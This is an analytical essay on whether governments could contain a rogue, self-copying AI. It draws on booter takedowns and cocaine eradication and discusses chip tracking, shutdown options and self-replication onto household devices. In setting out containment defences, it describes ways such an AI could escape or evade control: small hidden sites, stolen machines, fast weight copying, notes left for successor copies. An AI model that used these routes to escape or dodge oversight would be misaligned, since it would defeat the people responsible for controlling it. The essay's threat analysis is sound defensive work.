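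Attackers can also change their methods. From March 2019 the number of attacks the decoys detected levelled off, but the totals that booters published on their own websites kept growing. The researchers think booters were moving to a kind of attack that the decoys did not record. Anyone relying only on the decoys would have overestimated the success of the FBI's operation, and a government that counted rogue AI on only one kind of computer could make the same mistake.

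In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the takedown researchers argue for the modest aim of making sure "the market never feels stable again". They would count it as a success if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. Police made 27 more seizures in December 2024.

### How far the booter evidence applies to AI

The cheapest of these actions worked by frightening or informing people, and there is little reason to expect them to work on a rogue AI. A police warning may convince a teenager that a game isn't worth a criminal record, but a program can't get a criminal record. LoPucki argues that people could deter a program from particular ways of reaching its goals, but not from the goals themselves. Six weeks may therefore be an optimistic estimate of how long a takedown would hold back a rogue AI that was as easy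 to move as a booter.

But a booter is very easy to move, because its owner needs only a new web address, a copy of the site and a message to the customers. The machines that carry the attacks belong to strangers. A capable AI model needs far more computing power, which may be harder to find again. A booter also has a human owner who can rebuild it from outside if every working copy disappears. These differences favour the people trying to suppress a rogue AI. The booter cases are therefore good evidence that something can survive the loss of its visible parts when its niche is intact, but they can't be used to estimate a displacement ratio for rogue AI.

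These cases apply more directly to people who use AI to commit crimes. If a company closes such a person's account, the person can switch to another company's model or download an open-weight one, much as some booter customers tried another site. The person would still be in control and would only have changed tools, so this would not be a rogue AI returning.

Air and colleagues also distinguish between an AI that people deliberately release to spread by itself and one that starts to spread on its own initiative. But the first kind could become a rogue AI if the person who released it lost control of it. The authorities would then have to find the surviving copies and stop that person from releasing the AI again.

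## The argument that rogue AI can be denied places to go

The Andes have plenty of the cheap, remote hillsides where coca grows. The most capable AI models need expensive chips that come from a handful of factories and are mostly in large data centres. If a rogue AI depends on such chips, governments may be able to deny it places to start again, which they never managed with cocaine. The argument is strongest for a system that has not yet spread far, and it weakens as ordinary machines become able to run dangerous models.

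### How chips differ from coca fields

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to figures in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory they use, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

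Coca growers had plenty of land, and Kennedy and colleagues thought they could easily expand their fields fiftyfold. But anyone who wanted fifty times as many AI chips would have to get them from the same few factories as everyone else.

A rogue AI may also have no customers, for example if it runs on stolen computing time. Destroying cocaine raises its price, which gives suppliers an extra reason to replace it, but removing such an AI would not have this effect. However, governments can shrink the cocaine trade by treating heavy users, and they would have no equivalent way to weaken this kind of AI.

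Landowners and computer owners also have different interests. A Peruvian farmer earned money from coca and had good reason to hide it. A company whose computers a rogue AI has broken into loses electricity and computing time, and will usually want the AI gone. But a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, may not look closely at a customer who pays the bills.

A rogue AI could relocate faster than coca growing, which took about five years to shift from Peru to Colombia. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte. A gigabit-per-second connection could copy a model of that size in a little over two hours.

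### Finding the hardware

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need in an emergency. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the development of more powerful AI. The list starts with tracing, because governments must identify a machine before they can switch it off. Investigators might follow the AI system's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. The trail could lead to a few data centres, but if it leads to personal computers all over the world, Barnett and colleagues think tracing might be impossible.

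Tracing would be faster if governments already knew where the chips were. Barnett and colleagues judge that the technology for tracking shipments through manufacturers is ready, but that chips able to report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, proposes adding location reporting to existing chips through a software update.

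The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But it has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

The main difficulty is that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If a copy of a model needed eight chips, a site just under that size could run about 1,250 copies. One percent of the chips held by small and unknown owners could run 4,200 copies.

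Even a government that controlled 99 percent of the world's AI chips, and so had excellent control over training, might therefore leave a rogue AI with more chips than it needed. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly expect that, as dangerous activities require less hardware, the search for hidden sites will fail before the tracking of new chips or the control of known data centres does.

Investigators would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the American president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and they had to identify the attacker before they could shape an international response. At first, such an attack could easily look like the work of a foreign government, possibly one whose help the Americans needed.

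### Switching the machines off

Shutting down a rogue AI in a few known data centres is fairly simple, because the operator or the power company can cut the electricity. But the authorities must reach every site before the system copies itself elsewhere, and be willing to interrupt the computers' lawful work. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in off-switches, but the designer of one such scheme, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that new hardware takes years to make and longer to replace the old.

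In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered the opposite extreme, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world, or soon will, and threatens human survival. Vermeer examined three options for the United States to respond alone and at short notice, and found none of them reliable.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and a metal-clad building cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. The pulse would probably damage the power grid more than the computers, and people would need the grid to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

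Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States would have the best chance by disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. If all the servers shut down, most name lookups would fail after about a day. But people need names more than programs do, and a capable AI could keep a list of the addresses. Cutting cables would be slower and less complete, since more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned and over 1,000 exchange points connect networks on land. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

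Vermeer thinks other AI tools might be somewhat more promising, though still speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing time the rogue AI needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. But a tool capable enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

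These findings are a strong reason not to wait until a rogue AI has spread everywhere. They have little bearing on a system with fifty copies in four data centres, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as power cuts. Vermeer prefers such measures to a pulse when the targets are known, and recommends planning them with other countries before a crisis.

### Refusing to serve it

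A rogue AI that rents computers needs an account with a cloud company and some way to pay. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and freelance work websites should check more carefully who their customers are, or at least check that a human is behind each account. This works only if the AI can't find a careless provider and can't borrow or steal a real person's identity.

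Cloud companies already do part of this by routinely suspending accounts and turning away customers who break their rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main weakness is that a customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and the method does not cover computers that people own.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an official register that ties each AI agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Organisations would refuse any agent not on the register, so an official could withdraw an agent's authority everywhere by changing its entry. A rogue AI could not simply open a new account under another name, because no person or company would be legally responsible for it.

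The Colombian case partly supports this argument. The US Treasury's blacklist hurt the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers because Colombian banks honoured it too. But the brothers needed banks because they wanted to own drugstores and pass them on to their children. A rogue AI on stolen computers doesn't pay rent and could get by without a bank account. Refusing it service would probably force it to steal computing power instead of renting it in data centres. That would help, because theft risks detection and stolen machines are usually worse, but it wouldn't remove the AI.

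### Countries that stay outside an agreement

These measures work only within a country's borders unless governments agree to apply them together. Barnett describes an agreement in which states move their large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and let other states check that they comply. The agreement is mainly meant to stop anyone from training dangerous models. To stop a rogue AI that already exists, governments would need something faster, such as a shared list of machines to switch off and officials in each country with the power to do it the same day.

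Some states would refuse to join. Others might join but hide chips in military sites, or stockpile them beforehand in case of a ban, and smugglers would supply buyers who appear in no records. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few states that refuse, but not if those states hold a lot of hardware.

Rogue AI seems easier to deny refuge than cocaine traffickers were. General Noriega welcomed traffickers to Panama because they paid him. A government that refused to sign a treaty or admit foreign inspectors would still have its own reasons to remove an uncontrolled AI from its power stations and banks. It might act late, though, if it suspected that the warning was an American trick, or it might think it could use the AI for its own purposes.

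Police can burn ten tonnes of cocaine in front of witnesses, but nobody can show that the last copy of a file is gone. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much cheaper never to train a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one. A table of ways governments could lose control lists the release of autonomous AI as almost impossible to reverse. The people who have done most to develop hardware controls thus recommend them mainly for prevention, and are much less confident about recapturing an AI that has already escaped.

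### Small models on household devices

Open-weight models avoid many of these controls, so the amount of hardware they need is crucial. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tried to find out how little hardware is enough. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models may be only months from spreading across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens.

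Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main experiments. In one, the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters by dividing it among 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold the whole model. In another, they released a self-copying program on a network of eight simulated devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the program reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

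Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. Saxton also put a much smaller model on a cheap household computer and asked it to control three devices. It followed its rules fairly well, but then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

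Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the software project Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had told the program to spread, launched it themselves and left the simulated devices without passwords. These are good reasons not to treat the test as a realistic test of an escape, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. One experiment ran a model on the boxes and the other tested whether a program could spread, so neither showed a program doing both.

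But the trend matters more than the present result, because small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A model with nine billion parameters could already set itself up on eight of nine kinds of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The Cali organisation's instruction manuals served a similar purpose, though traffickers still had to read them and practise.

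Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to double every few days and to be difficult to shut down. A slow, error-prone model on television boxes might be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Governments could then keep the strongest models out of reach but fail to eliminate the weak ones.

That division may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and controlling data centres would then no longer help much. Manufacturers could still leave fewer household devices open to intrusion, whatever the AI's abilities, by shipping them with passwords and automatic security updates.

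### A hypothetical takedown of 1,000 copies

Suppose, using invented numbers, a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, each on its own machine. The authorities remove 700, and the remaining 300 double in number every week as long as they can find free machines.

If the machines still open to the AI can hold 2,000 copies, the surviving copies grow to 600 after one week and 1,200 after two, passing the original 1,000 on the thirteenth day. If those machines can hold only 350 copies, growth stops within two days, 650 short of the original number.

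Now suppose that the authorities do much better and remove 950 copies:

| Copies removed | Survivors | With room for 2,000 | With room for 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | Back to 1,000 in 12 days | Stops at 350 after 2 days |
| 950 | 50 | Back to 1,000 in 30 days | Stops at 350 after 20 days |

Removing another 250 copies delays regrowth by 18 days. Reducing the room for copies from 2,000 to 350 lowers their number by 1,650 in the long run, however many the authorities removed at first. The room left for copies therefore matters more than the size of the takedown, unless the takedown removes every copy. Faster copying does not change this, because it fills the available room sooner but does not add to it.

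The example oversimplifies growth, because copies would have more trouble finding free machines as the supply ran down. Under a standard equation for growth that slows as room runs out, 300 survivors with room for 2,000 would need about two and a half weeks to reach 1,000, instead of the example's 12 days.

The limit can also rise. If shops sold 20 new insecure devices a week, the room for copies would grow from 350 to 1,000 in about eight months, so someone would have to keep securing devices. An AI that discovered a new way to break into computers could raise the limit suddenly. This is the strongest reply to the example, because the AI's own ability partly determines how many places it has to go, whereas coca farmers could only move to land that already existed.

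The Colombian police took more than sixteen months to find Escobar after he escaped from prison. A rogue AI whose copies doubled every week would have filled every machine open to it in far less time, so defenders would have to secure machines within days or beforehand.

### Observations that would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be the smallest set of machines on which an AI can keep itself going without human help. Black and colleagues designed tests of the separate abilities this requires. A fuller test would run for months and make the system find its own computing power, replace lost copies and cover its costs by whatever means its testers allowed. Controlling hardware would have a good chance of working if the system needed a rack of data-centre chips, but if a few television boxes were enough, it would have a good chance only against stronger systems.

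Researchers would then need to count how much of that hardware is outside cooperating countries or belongs to owners nobody can identify. The number of machines is more informative than their share of the world total. For data-centre chips, the count is incomplete but improving. Koopmanschap and Barten left out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, the hardware a small rogue AI would use.

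Researchers could use a closed network to test whether the hypothetical example describes real behaviour. They could put passwords on the devices, let copies spread, remove 70 percent of the copies, and vary how many of the remaining devices defenders secure. If the supply of open devices limits the number of copies, that number should settle at a level that depends on how many devices are open and hardly at all on how many copies the researchers removed. If the copies keep finding ways into secured devices, the case for denying them places to go is much weaker.

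Real incidents may eventually provide better evidence. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of containment, but that full escape is still hypothetical. If one does escape, investigators should record where its copies are running before any takedown and keep counting them afterwards, on rented, stolen and household machines. They would also need to distinguish surviving copies from unrelated systems that had started running on the same machines. Without a count from before the takedown, they could not calculate a displacement ratio, a problem analysts of the Florida crackdown have had since the 1980s.
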